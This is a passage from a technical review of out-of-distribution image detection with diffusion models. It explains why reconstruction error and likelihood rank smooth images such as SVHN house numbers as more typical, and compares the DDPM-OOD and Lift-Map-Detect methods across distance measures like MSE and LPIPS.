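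A low error on a smooth image therefore means that the denoiser has removed the noise. It passes the coarse coefficient through nearly unchanged ($h = 0.99$) and sets the fine one almost to zero ($h = 0.01$), and both are correct for a blank image. This requires only that fine detail is usually faint in the training images, not that the denoiser has learned what blank images depict.

One might instead measure how much the denoiser changes the noisy image, on the theory that strange images need more correction. In the Gaussian model the expected size of the change is

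$$\sum_k (1-h_k)^2\left(c_k^2+\sigma^2\right).$$

The norm of the estimated noise depends on the image through the same term as the error does, $(1-h_k)^2c_k^2$, so it gives the same ranking at any single noise level. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also show this reversal. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimated noise, combined over many timesteps, had a smaller norm for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images.

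### Local averaging in trained networks

Real images are not Gaussian, and a trained network does not multiply fixed patterns by fixed factors. Two studies from before 2025 examined what denoising networks do instead.

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed every additive constant from four kinds of convolutional denoiser so that the networks would work at noise levels outside the training range. A network trained on noise levels up to 10 (with pixel values from 0 to 255) still denoised well at 90. The change also made the networks easier to analyse, because the output for any noisy image $y$ is exactly a matrix times the input, $f(y) = A_y y$, although the matrix differs from one input to the next. Each row of $A_y$ lists the weights with which the network averages noisy pixels to produce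 one output pixel.

Mohan and colleagues plotted these weights for individual pixels. The weights for each pixel always summed to one, although some were negative. In uniform regions, the network averaged over a wide area, and near an edge it averaged along one side without crossing the edge. It averaged over larger areas when the noise increased.

The error in a flat region follows directly. Averaging $N$ pixels with the same true value $a$ divides the noise variance by $N$, so the expected squared error is

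$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

This expression doesn't depend on $a$ or on what the picture shows. A patch of clear sky and a painted wall behind a house number have the same error if they are equally large and flat, even if the network was trained on only one of them.

Texture greatly increases the error. At timestep 100 of the original DDPM schedule, $\sigma$ is about 0.34, so averaging a flat 8 by 8 patch leaves an error of about 0.0018 per pixel. Now suppose the true pixel values vary unpredictably within the patch, with a standard deviation of 0.2. By the formula for $h_k$, the best achievable error per pixel is about $0.04 \times 0.116/(0.04+0.116) = 0.030$, roughly 16 times as large. This holds even if the model trained on this kind of texture. Training on a texture helps only if it makes the detail predictable, as when the position of one eye in a face indicates the position of the other.

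Mohan and colleagues also counted how many dimensions the networks preserved. At $\sigma = 50$, most singular values of $A_y$ were close to zero, so the network discarded most of the 1,600 dimensions of a 40 by 40 image. The few it kept contained nearly all of the clean image. The total squared error was then about $\sigma^2 d$, where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions kept. A network that averages all $N$ pixels of a completely flat image keeps just one dimension, so the squared error per pixel is again $\sigma^2/N$.

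On average, $d$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$, so the error grew like $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$. With less noise, the networks detected and kept more features of the image. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the factors depend only on the noise level and the training variances.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the principle behind this kind of network to a newer architecture. Mohan and colleagues studied ordinary photographs and did not test OOD detection, so applying their findings to house numbers is an inference from how the filters work.

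### Harmonic patterns that follow the image

The second study is closer to diffusion models, because its denoisers also generated images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained networks on up to 100,000 faces, at 80 by 80 pixels, and decomposed the output for a given noisy image $y$ as

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\langle y, e_k(y)\rangle\, e_k(y).$$

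Here the $e_k$ are patterns, the angle brackets measure how much of a pattern the noisy image contains, and the $\lambda_k$ are shrinkage factors that play the same role as $h_k$. The patterns and the factors now depend on the image. For a noisy face, the patterns were waves along contours and across smooth regions, and finer waves had smaller factors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

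The error formula they use for this kind of denoiser, with the patterns held fixed, is the same as the one derived above, with $\lambda_k$ in place of $h_k$. They then ask how low the error could go if the factors could depend on the clean image itself. The best factor is $\lambda_k = c_k^2/(c_k^2+\sigma^2)$, where $c_k$ is the image's own coefficient, and the resulting error is

$$\sum_k \frac{c_k^2\sigma^2}{c_k^2+\sigma^2}.$$

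The training variance $L_k$ has dropped out. Up to a factor of less than 2, the sum equals $\sigma^2$ times the number of coefficients larger than the noise, plus the sum of the squares of the smaller ones. It therefore measures how complex the image is at that noise level, not whether the image resembles the training data.

In the three-coefficient example, this ideal denoiser still has an error of 1.50 for the typical image, but only 1.00 for the bright blank one. Raising the noise to $\sigma = 10$ also helps less than before, because the bright blank image now has an error of 90 instead of 250, and that error could not exceed 100 however extreme the coarse coefficient was. Real denoisers don't have access to the clean image, so they fall somewhere between the two cases. Still, the comparison suggests that the better a network adapts to each image, the less its reconstruction error depends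 on what it was trained on.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether the architecture itself favours harmonic patterns or whether networks learn them only because they suit faces. They trained a network on 100,000 pictures of a disk on a plain background, in which only five things varied: the disk's horizontal and vertical position, its size, and the brightness of the disk and of the background. With little noise, the best denoiser would keep those five directions of variation and discard everything else, for a total error of about $5\sigma^2$. The trained network kept the five, but it also partly kept waves of shading along the disk's edge and across the background, which no training image contained. As the noise decreased, it kept more of these waves and fell further short of the best possible error.

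This is probably their most relevant experiment for anomaly detection, although they did not design it for that purpose. A network that partly preserves smooth shading absent from all its training images should also restore smooth shading in unfamiliar images fairly well. Another experiment supports this reading. They applied one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every face, which kept the same information but removed the smoothness. The network denoised the shuffled faces substantially worse than the originals.

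*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence for the harmonic patterns in U-Nets, the convolutional networks that most of the OOD literature uses, but a transformer-based diffusion model did not appear to have them. Transformers may still miss smooth images, because the Gaussian calculation assumes only that fine detail varies less than coarse structure, regardless of architecture. A direct comparison of the two architectures on smooth OOD images would be more informative than either argument.

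### From denoising error to likelihood

In the Gaussian example, the likelihood initially detected an anomaly that the error at $\sigma = 1$ missed. The two scores are closely related, because adding up the denoising error over all noise levels gives the likelihood. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2023) proves this for individual images, building on a 2005 result about averages.

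They describe the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$. Let $\mathrm{mmse}(x,\gamma)$ be the expected squared error of the best denoiser on the image $x$ at that ratio. The first step compares two distributions: noisy copies of $x$, and noisy copies of training images in general. When $\gamma = 0$, there is nothing but noise and the two are identical. As the noise clears, they move apart, and the divergence between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows at a rate of exactly half of $\mathrm{mmse}(x,\gamma)$. Adding up this growth over all values of $\gamma$, and comparing it with the same calculation for Gaussian data, gives

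$$-\log p(x) = \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi e) - \frac12\int_0^\infty\left(\frac{n}{1+\gamma}-\mathrm{mmse}(x,\gamma)\right)d\gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the image. The fraction $n/(1+\gamma)$ is the average denoising error for standard Gaussian data. It keeps the integral finite and does not depend on $x$. When comparing two images, everything cancels except the error curves:

$$\log p(x_A)-\log p(x_B) = \frac12\int_0^\infty\left[\mathrm{mmse}(x_B,\gamma)-\mathrm{mmse}(x_A,\gamma)\right]d\gamma .$$

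If image A has the lower error at every noise level, it must have the higher likelihood.

We can check this with the Gaussian model. With $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$, each coefficient contributes $c_k^2/(1+\gamma L_k)^2$ to the part of the error that depends on the image. Half the integral of this over $\gamma$ is $c_k^2/(2L_k)$, the coefficient's term in the log-likelihood, which is 4.5 for the bright blank image. About 99% of that comes from noise levels above $\sigma = 1$, which is why the error at $\sigma = 1$ gave so little sign of the anomaly.

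The formula is exact only for the best denoiser. A worse denoiser has a larger average error on the training distribution, so using it in the formula can only overestimate the average negative log-likelihood on that distribution. Kong and colleagues used this to get better estimates from existing CIFAR-10 models without retraining them. For a standard DDPM, their integral gave −3.56 bits per dimension on test images, compared with −3.44 from the usual bound. For an improved version, it gave −4.09 compared with −3.58. These values can be negative because the likelihoods are densities over continuous values. The guarantee does not cover OOD images, on which a network's error may be higher or lower than the best denoiser's.

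*ItDPDM* (2025) builds on the relation to define a diffusion model for discrete data with a different kind of noise. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) uses the relation to find the noise levels at which a feature of an image matters, by comparing the lowest possible denoising error with and without knowledge of that feature.

### Diffusion likelihood on house numbers

If SVHN images are easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 images at nearly every noise level, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 should assign them higher likelihood. Liu and colleagues measured AUROCs for diffusion likelihood of 0.180 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.193 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, and 0.974 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. The two AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN add up to 1.15, so diffusion likelihood depends on the training set somewhat more than the Glow likelihoods did, but still not much.

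Liu and colleagues computed these likelihoods by following each image along a deterministic path to pure noise and tracking the change in density, rather than by adding up denoising errors. The two methods would agree exactly for a perfect denoiser but may differ for a trained network, so the identity explains the 0.180 only to the extent that the network is close to the best denoiser on house numbers too.

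*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* gives more direct evidence by plotting a CIFAR-10 model's average training loss at each timestep for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. SVHN had the lower loss across the whole range, like the ordinary blank image in the Gaussian example. With a model trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had the lower loss at low noise but the higher loss at high noise. The bright blank image shows the same pattern, since it is simple in its details but unusual in its large-scale structure. Digits fit that description too, compared with the clothing the model was trained on.

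Yet diffusion likelihood also fails on that pair, with an AUROC of 0.172 in Liu and colleagues' tests. The weighting in the integral may explain this. In terms of $\sigma$, half of $d\gamma$ becomes $\sigma^{-3}d\sigma$ (in absolute value), so a given difference in squared error counts 1,000 times as much around $\sigma = 0.1$ as around $\sigma = 1$. Errors are smaller at low noise, which partly offsets this weighting, but the digits' advantage at low noise can still outweigh their disadvantage at high noise.

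The same paper lists an AUROC of 0.941 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN for the loss combined over all timesteps, which does not fit the loss curves. If SVHN has the lower loss throughout, treating high loss as suspicious should give an AUROC below 0.5. Perhaps the calculation treated low loss as suspicious, in which case the conventional figure would be 0.059, nearly the same as Graham and colleagues' 0.061 for Glow. Otherwise the table and the curves contradict each other. The curves agree with Liu and colleagues' likelihoods, so they are more credible than the table.

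### The most probable images

Under the Gaussian model, the most probable image has every coefficient at zero, so it is the average training image, with no detail of its own. By the typical-set argument, a sampler would almost never return it. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the corresponding images in trained diffusion models.

They started the ordinary sampling process, stopped at a chosen noise level, and from there followed a deterministic path towards high density. This path ends at the most probable clean image given the noisy one if the data are Gaussian, but it is an approximation for real data, so they tested it with a CIFAR-10 model. At every noise level they tried, the path's endpoint was more probable than all 512 ordinary samples generated from the same noisy image.

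They then applied the method to larger models of faces, churches and general photographs. Starting the path at a high noise level produced nearly blank images. Moderate levels produced something like cartoons, with clear outlines and flat areas of colour, and low levels produced blurry photographs. All were more probable than normal samples, although the training sets contained no cartoons. The Gaussian model predicts the blank and blurry images but not the cartoons, because it can't keep an outline sharp while removing the texture beside it. The cartoons look more like the output of a denoiser whose patterns follow contours, as in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' study, though neither paper tested that connection.

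Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 test photographs of faces at six strengths and computed the likelihood of every version. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, including the originals, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by PNG file size. The heavily blurred copies probably inflate that correlation, as the solid colours and pure noise did in Serrà and colleagues' data.

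The blurring result is stronger evidence than the correlation. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, colour and framing as well as in detail, so comparing the two datasets cannot isolate the cause. A blurred face has the same subject and framing as the original, and removing its detail was enough to raise the likelihood. In the Gaussian model, blurring would also lower the reconstruction error at every noise level, because it shrinks the fine coefficients and leaves the coarse ones almost unchanged.

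## Reconstruction from many noise levels: the DDPM-OOD experiments

In the hand calculation, a blank but unusually bright image went undetected at one noise level and stood out at another. A detector that tries many noise levels might therefore catch images that any single level would miss. Graham and colleagues built such a detector in 2022 and published it at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. Later papers call it DDPM-OOD. The results are now dated, but the experiments are still useful because they vary the noise levels and the distance measure separately.

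### The algorithm

Graham and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. To score an image, they:

1. add noise at timestep 10 and run the reverse process back to a clean image, then start again from timesteps 20, 30 and so on up to 1000, which gives 100 restorations;
2. measure the MSE and the LPIPS distance between the input and each restoration, which gives 200 errors;
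3. convert each error to a Z-score, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the same error on a validation set of in-distribution images;
4. average the 200 Z-scores.

The Z-scores matter because errors grow with the noise, so the high noise levels would dominate an average of raw errors. As an invented example, suppose in-distribution images have a mean MSE of 0.010 (standard deviation 0.002) at a low noise level and 0.40 (standard deviation 0.10) at a high one. An image with errors of 0.014 and 0.40 has Z-scores of 2 and 0, which average 1, compared with 0 for a normal image. Its raw errors average 0.207, compared with 0.205 for a normal image, a difference that is easy to miss.

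An unusually low error gives a negative Z-score, which makes the image look more normal. Graham and colleagues also tried two standard outlier detectors on the errors, a Gaussian mixture model and a one-class support vector machine. Either can in principle flag a set of errors that is unusual in any direction. The plain average did at least as well on all 15 test pairs. But they tried these detectors only on MSE and LPIPS together, so it is unclear whether either could have corrected the reversal with MSE alone.

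### What it costs

The standard sampler takes 10 steps from timestep 10, 20 from timestep 20, and so on, with one network evaluation per step. All 100 restorations would need 50,500 evaluations. Graham and colleagues used a faster sampler, PLMS, that covers the whole range in 100 steps. The restorations then need $1+2+\dots+100 = 5{,}050$ evaluations, about as many as the standard sampler needs to generate five new images.

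Most of this computation was unnecessary. With 25 starting levels instead of 100, the method used 1,225 evaluations and the AUROC fell by only 0.006 on average. With 13 levels, it used 637 evaluations and the average drop was 0.015. With fewer than 13, the AUROC fell quickly on some dataset pairs. For example, with four levels it fell from 0.974 to 0.822 on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

Restorations from different noise levels can also run in parallel, so with enough hardware they take only as long as the slowest one. Even so, Graham and colleagues thought the method was better suited to medical imaging, where taking minutes to give a warning is acceptable, than to self-driving cars.

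### More noise levels or a different distance?

DDPM-OOD had the best average rank of the nine methods that Graham and colleagues compared. The runner-up was density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which flags inputs with unusual combinations of statistics from a Glow model. DDPM-OOD beat DoSE on 13 of the 15 pairs, although by 0.004 or less on three of those.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD reached 0.979. It differs from earlier reconstruction methods by using many noise levels and by measuring LPIPS as well as pixel error. The table shows what each contributes. For the single-level rows, Graham and colleagues adapted AnoDDPM, a method for finding local defects.

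| Noise levels | Distance | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CelebA against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, $t=250$ | MSE | 0.378 | 0.602 | 0.673 | 0.904 | 0.918 |
| One, $t=500$ | MSE | 0.510 | 0.641 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.815 |
| 100 | MSE | 0.402 | 0.703 | 0.775 | 0.973 | 0.924 |
| 100 | LPIPS | 0.985 | 0.505 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.954 |
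| 100 | Both | 0.979 | 0.685 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| 2 | Both | 0.918 | 0.465 | 0.988 | 0.833 | 0.390 |

With MSE as the distance, going from one noise level to 100 raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN only from 0.378 to 0.402, so SVHN images still tended to have the lower errors. Using a single, higher noise level removed this reversal but left detection near chance, and it lowered the AUROC on SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.904 to 0.748. Replacing MSE with LPIPS corrected the reversal, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.402 to 0.985. With both distances combined, even two noise levels gave 0.918.

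This also affects the comparison with autoencoders, which Graham and colleagues scored by pixel error without LPIPS. LPIPS might have improved the autoencoders' results too, so a fair comparison uses MSE for both. By MSE, the diffusion model did better than the plain autoencoder (0.402 against 0.032) but still worse than chance.

The diffusion model's pixel error depends more on the training data than the autoencoder's does. With MSE, the diffusion model's AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and for the reverse test add up to 1.38, compared with 1.03 for the autoencoder and 2 for a perfect detector. Using both distances raises the sum to 1.97.

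Graham and colleagues explain the autoencoders' failure by saying that OOD images with more complicated textures than the training images get high errors, while those with simpler textures get low errors. They apply this explanation only to autoencoders, but their diffusion model's MSE results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN follow the same pattern.

### Why high noise does not rescue the pixel error

At the highest noise levels the restoration is a fresh sample $x'$ from the model, independent of the input $x$. If the model has learned the training distribution well, the expected squared error is

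$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\bar m\rVert^2 + V,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average training image and $V$ is the total variance of the training images. $V$ is the same for every input, so the error measures only how far the image lies from the training average. House numbers have average colours similar to those of CIFAR-10 images and vary less, so they should lie closer to the average and have the lower error. At low noise they have the lower error because they lack texture. The pixel error is therefore likely to rank them incorrectly at both ends of the range, for different reasons, and averaging over the range cannot correct that.

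High noise helps more when the OOD images are simple but far from the average, like the bright blank image. Graham and colleagues repeated their tests with both distances but without the higher starting levels. With only levels up to $t = 200$, the AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.697 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and from 0.685 to 0.456 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, but only from 0.979 to 0.908 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

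This qualifies one of their suggestions. Restorations from high noise looked unrelated to the input, so they thought these might add little to detection in small images and users could perhaps omit them. That may be true of some pairs, but a restoration that looks nothing like the input can still show that the input is far from average.

### House numbers shown to a model of faces

Pixel error reached 0.775 when the training set was CelebA and the anomalies were SVHN, so it does not always favour house numbers. This is weak detection, but it ranks the two datasets in the right order. Glow's likelihood (0.059) and the plain autoencoder (0.027) ranked the same pair mostly in the wrong order.

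A decomposition in Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, helps to explain how this can happen. Let $D_p$ be the best possible denoiser for the training distribution $p$, let $D_q$ be the best one for the OOD distribution $q$, and write $E_q(D)$ for the average squared error of a denoiser $D$ on images from $q$. On noisy images from $q$, $D_q$ returns the posterior mean, so any other denoiser has an extra error equal to its squared distance from that output. It follows that

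$$E_q(D_p)-E_p(D_p) = \big[E_q(D_q)-E_p(D_p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_p(x_\sigma)-D_q(x_\sigma)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the average error on OOD images minus the average error on in-distribution images. When it is negative, the ranking is reversed on average. The bracket compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser, and is negative when the OOD images are easier. The last term is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser and cannot be negative.

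In the earlier Gaussian example at $\sigma = 1$, the model of detailed images had an average error of 1.500 on detailed images and 1.266 on smoother ones, for which the best possible error was 1.082. The smoother images were easier by $1.500 - 1.082 = 0.418$, and the penalty for using the wrong model on them was $1.266 - 1.082 = 0.184$. Because the penalty was smaller than the advantage, the model's error was 0.234 lower on the smoother images than on the detailed ones.

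With faces as the training set, the penalty is probably larger. CelebA faces are centred and similar in layout, so a face model can learn strong priors about where eyes and mouths belong, and it will apply them to a house number. CIFAR-10 images vary much more, so a model trained on them learns fewer such priors. Faces may also be easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 images, which would reduce the house numbers' advantage. The AUROCs do not show which effect matters more. The decomposition applies to a single denoising step, whereas Graham and colleagues ran the full reverse process. Either way, the variety and detail of the training images, as well as smoothness, affect whether the ranking reverses.

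### Faces shown to a model of CIFAR-10

LPIPS worked almost perfectly on house numbers, but with CIFAR-10 against the faces in CelebA it scored 0.505, while MSE scored 0.703. Combining them gave 0.685, slightly worse than MSE alone. The plain autoencoder did better than any of these, at 0.753.

Tests on house numbers alone would have favoured dropping MSE, but a detector that used only LPIPS would have been useless against faces. This is a good reason to combine them. The combined score was never more than 0.02 below the better of the two on any of the 15 pairs, and on most it was higher than either. But averaging doesn't help when a kind of image has low errors by both measures, because the average will be low too.

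### Flipped images

Graham and colleagues also used flipped copies of each test set as OOD images. They present these as further test pairs, but flips are also a good way to separate content from smoothness, because an upside-down photograph has the same colours and the same amount of texture as the original. The bracket in the decomposition above is exactly zero, since the best denoiser for flipped images just flips the image, applies the original denoiser and flips the result back. Smoothness therefore has no effect, and only the penalty for using the wrong denoiser remains.

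| Training set | Vertical flip | Horizontal flip |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.933 | 0.503 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.886 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.632 | 0.505 |
| SVHN | 0.582 | 0.616 |

A mirrored face is still an ordinary face, so the 0.503 for mirrored faces is not a failure. Most mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs also look ordinary. Upside-down faces were easy to detect, and the best method without diffusion, a version of MemAE with an extra layer and a larger memory, scored 0.803.

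The detector's score of only 0.632 on upside-down CIFAR-10 images is more worrying, because a person would notice an upside-down truck at once. It suggests that the CIFAR-10 model's errors depend only weakly on what an image shows. If so, the near-perfect score on house numbers must come largely from other differences between the two datasets, which LPIPS happens to rank correctly.

Vertical flips of SVHN were the hardest vertical flips to detect, although no method without diffusion got an AUROC above 0.53 on them. Leaving out starting levels above $t = 400$ raised the AUROC on these flips from 0.582 to 0.636. This may be because high noise hides the digit completely, so its orientation no longer affects the result. The same change lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.685 to 0.505, so no single range of noise levels is best in every case.

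### Medical images

Success on small benchmark images may not carry over to practice, so Graham and colleagues also tested the method on MedNIST, a medical dataset with 10,000 images in each of six classes: hand X-rays, chest X-rays, chest CT, abdominal CT, head CT and breast MRI. They trained a model on each class and treated the other five as OOD, first at the original 64 by 64 pixels and then on copies enlarged to 128 by 128.

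All 12 AUROCs were 0.993 or higher. Competing methods were less consistent. When the training class was chest X-rays at the smaller size, DoSE scored 0.765 and the likelihood alone scored 0.549. Graham and colleagues suggest that larger images remain recognisable at higher noise levels, so more of the 100 restorations carry useful information.

These results are relevant when a doctor gives a detector the wrong type of scan. Telling a hand from a head is easy, though, and plain autoencoders already scored between 0.895 and 0.997. The tests did not include subtler changes, such as a different scanner or an unfamiliar disease in the right organ. Graham and colleagues also did not report MSE and LPIPS separately for the scans, so we cannot tell whether pixel error alone would have been enough, or whether any class would have reversed.

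### Reruns by other groups

Two groups later ran DDPM-OOD on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and got very different results. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, reimplemented it from open-source code and reported an AUROC of 0.390, compared with the original 0.979. Shoushtari and colleagues (2025) used the official code with newly trained models and got 0.944.

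The distance measure may explain the low figure. Heng and colleagues also reported 0.659 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 0.636 on CelebA against SVHN. These are fairly close to the original results for MSE alone (0.703 and 0.775), while the 0.636 is far below the combined score of 1.000. But they describe the method as comparing perceptual quality, which suggests they knew about LPIPS, so this explanation remains a guess.

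Using fewer network evaluations is a less likely cause. Heng and colleagues used 350 per image, and Graham and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with 343. Javid and colleagues timed a version with 350 evaluations at 3.62 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor. Their accuracy table lists the same DDPM-OOD figures as the 2025 rerun, to the third decimal on all 12 pairs, so it does not count as a third independent test.

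## Reconstruction by masking and inpainting: one set of images, four distance measures

In the DDPM-OOD experiments, replacing pixel error with LPIPS raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.402 to 0.985. Liu and colleagues also found in 2023 that LPIPS separated the two datasets and pixel error did not, although they hid parts of each image instead of adding noise to all of it. They compared four distance measures, including SSIM, which adjusts for contrast but still ranks the datasets in the wrong order, so their comparison helps narrow down why LPIPS works.

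### Lift, Map, Detect

The method is called Lift, Map, Detect (LMD). To score an image, it:

1. divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and hides every other square, as on a checkerboard;
2. fills the hidden squares with a diffusion model trained on in-distribution images, which is called inpainting;
3. measures the LPIPS distance between the original and the filled-in image;
4. repeats this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and takes the median distance.

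In a 32 by 32 image, each square is 4 by 4 pixels.

An ordinary diffusion model can inpaint without further training. It starts from pure noise and runs the reverse process. After every step, the algorithm overwrites the visible squares with the original pixels, with noise added to match that step's noise level. The model therefore fills in the hidden squares next to a noisy copy of their true surroundings. After the last step, the visible squares match the original exactly, so all of the pixel error comes from the hidden half.

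Inpainting is random, so a single attempt can restore a familiar image badly or an unfamiliar one well. More attempts almost always improved detection, whichever distance measure Liu and colleagues used, but the gains levelled off at around ten attempts. The method is slow. If each attempt takes 1,000 steps, ten attempts need 10,000 network evaluations, about twice as many as the full version of DDPM-OOD.

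LMD averaged an AUROC of 0.907 over 12 dataset pairs, the highest of the eight methods compared. It scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.985 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, but only 0.607 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which differ in subject but hardly at all in smoothness.

### What a mask removes

Noise weakens fine detail across the whole image but leaves coarse structure in place. A mask removes some squares completely and leaves the rest intact, so the model has to fill the gaps by continuing both shapes and textures from the visible squares.

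A flat area is easy to continue. Take a single row of pixels, with brightness measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the values are Gaussian, neighbouring pixels have correlation $\rho$, and each pixel depends on the rest of the row only through its two neighbours. If the neighbours of a hidden pixel have values $a$ and $b$, the hidden value has posterior mean and variance

$$m = \frac{\rho\,(a+b)}{1+\rho^2}, \qquad v = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}.$$

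With $\rho = 0.9$, the variance $v$ is 0.105. An exact sampler draws a value from this distribution. In a typical training row, the true and drawn values scatter independently around the mean $m$, so the expected squared error is $2v = 0.21$. In a flat row of brightness $a$, the mean is $0.994a$, very close to the true value, so the error is about $v = 0.105$. For a gap of four pixels, the width of one square, the average errors are 0.41 for the typical row and 0.21 for the flat row.

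The flat row therefore has half the error of a training row, although no training row is flat. Nearly all of its error is false texture, small variations that the model adds because training images usually have them. Unusual brightness adds little error, because the model can estimate it from the visible neighbours. To match the error of a training row, a flat row would have to be almost 60 standard deviations from average brightness with a gap of one pixel, and about 16 with a gap of four. Heavy noise did expose the bright blank image in the earlier calculation, because it hid the brightness too. A real network adapts to the surrounding pixels, so it may add less texture to a flat area than this model does, which would lower the error further.

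The type of corruption made little difference on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Liu and colleagues tried six masks, including a single square in the centre and randomly chosen patches, and the AUROC stayed between 0.978 and 0.992. When they added noise at $t = 500$ instead of masking, and still used LPIPS and the median of ten attempts, the AUROC was 0.976.

The choice of mask matters more when the subject is small or varied. On MNIST against KMNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with a 16 by 16 grid, 0.984 with 8 by 8 and 0.923 with 4 by 4. A central square covering a quarter of the image did no better than chance, presumably because it hid most of the character. *Leveraging diffusion models for unsupervised out-of-distribution detection on image manifold* (Liu, Zhou and Weinberger, 2024), a longer account of the method, also reports tests on images of 256 by 256 pixels. A model trained on faces could fill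 large gaps accurately, so larger hidden patches slightly improved detection of other photographs. A model trained on bedrooms filled large gaps with plausible but different furniture, and smaller patches worked better.

### Four distance measures

Liu and colleagues then changed only the distance measure. Their fourth measure is the cosine distance between the SimCLRv2 features of the original image and those of the restoration. SimCLRv2 is a network that learns image features without labels, and cosine distance depends on the direction of the two feature vectors, not their length.

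| Distance | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | KMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.155 | 0.548 | 0.835 |
| SSIM | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.922 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 | 0.978 |
| SimCLRv2 | 0.970 | 0.713 | 0.920 |

On the house numbers in SVHN, changing the distance measure moved the AUROC from 0.155 to 0.992, while changing the mask moved it by 0.014. LPIPS did slightly worse than SSIM on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so its large advantage on SVHN probably does not come from a general ability to recognise unfamiliar subjects. On KMNIST against MNIST, no measure reversed the ranking, perhaps because misplaced strokes produce large errors, as they did for the autoencoder trained on clothing.

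Another group reported similar results the same year. In *Projection Regret*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) reran LMD with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can restore an image in one step, and got 0.979 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their own score, which uses noise instead of masks, gave 0.993 with LPIPS and 0.328 with SSIM.

### Why a small error can be a large LPIPS distance

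Liu and colleagues reported the reversal in 2023 without explaining it. The likeliest explanation starts from how LPIPS treats weak signals. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined the distance as

$$d(x,\hat x)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(u^l_{hw}(x)-u^l_{hw}(\hat x)\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

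At layer $l$, a pretrained network produces a list of activations, one per channel, at each of $H_l \times W_l$ positions. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, which gives $u^l_{hw}$. It then multiplies the differences between the two images' rescaled lists by channel weights $w_l$, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to human judgements.

The rescaling can make a faint change count heavily. Suppose a network has two channels, one for plain colour and one for fine texture. A plain patch produces weak activations of (0.1, 0), which false texture changes to (0.1, 0.1). In a patch with a strong response, false texture changes the activations from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). The squared difference is 0.01 in both cases. After rescaling, and with equal weights, it is 0.59 for the plain patch and 0.01 for the other, so the same change counts about 60 times as much in the plain patch.

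This could also resolve an apparent contradiction in the results. Liu and colleagues write that in the restored house numbers the noise "almost overwhelms the signals", yet these restorations usually have lower pixel error than those of CIFAR-10 images. Both can be true if the noise is small compared with the errors in a restored CIFAR-10 photograph but large compared with the faint detail of a house-number crop. MSE measures the absolute size of the errors, while LPIPS comes closer to measuring their size relative to the image's detail.

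The definition of LPIPS, the AUROCs and the noisy appearance of the restorations are published, but the idea that rescaling connects them is an inference. It assumes that plain areas produce weak activations in AlexNet, which may not be true because some of its first filters respond to uniform colour. Scoring the same restorations with and without the rescaling would test the inference.

*Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) reports a related test, in which rescaling only slightly improved agreement with human judgements on BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues' collection of image patches. This result is little help here because the main BAPPS task is to choose which of two distorted copies is closer to the same original. If that original is plain, rescaling magnifies the changes in both copies, and their order may stay the same. An OOD detector compares distances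 for different originals, so rescaling can magnify one distance much more than another.

### Why SSIM fails
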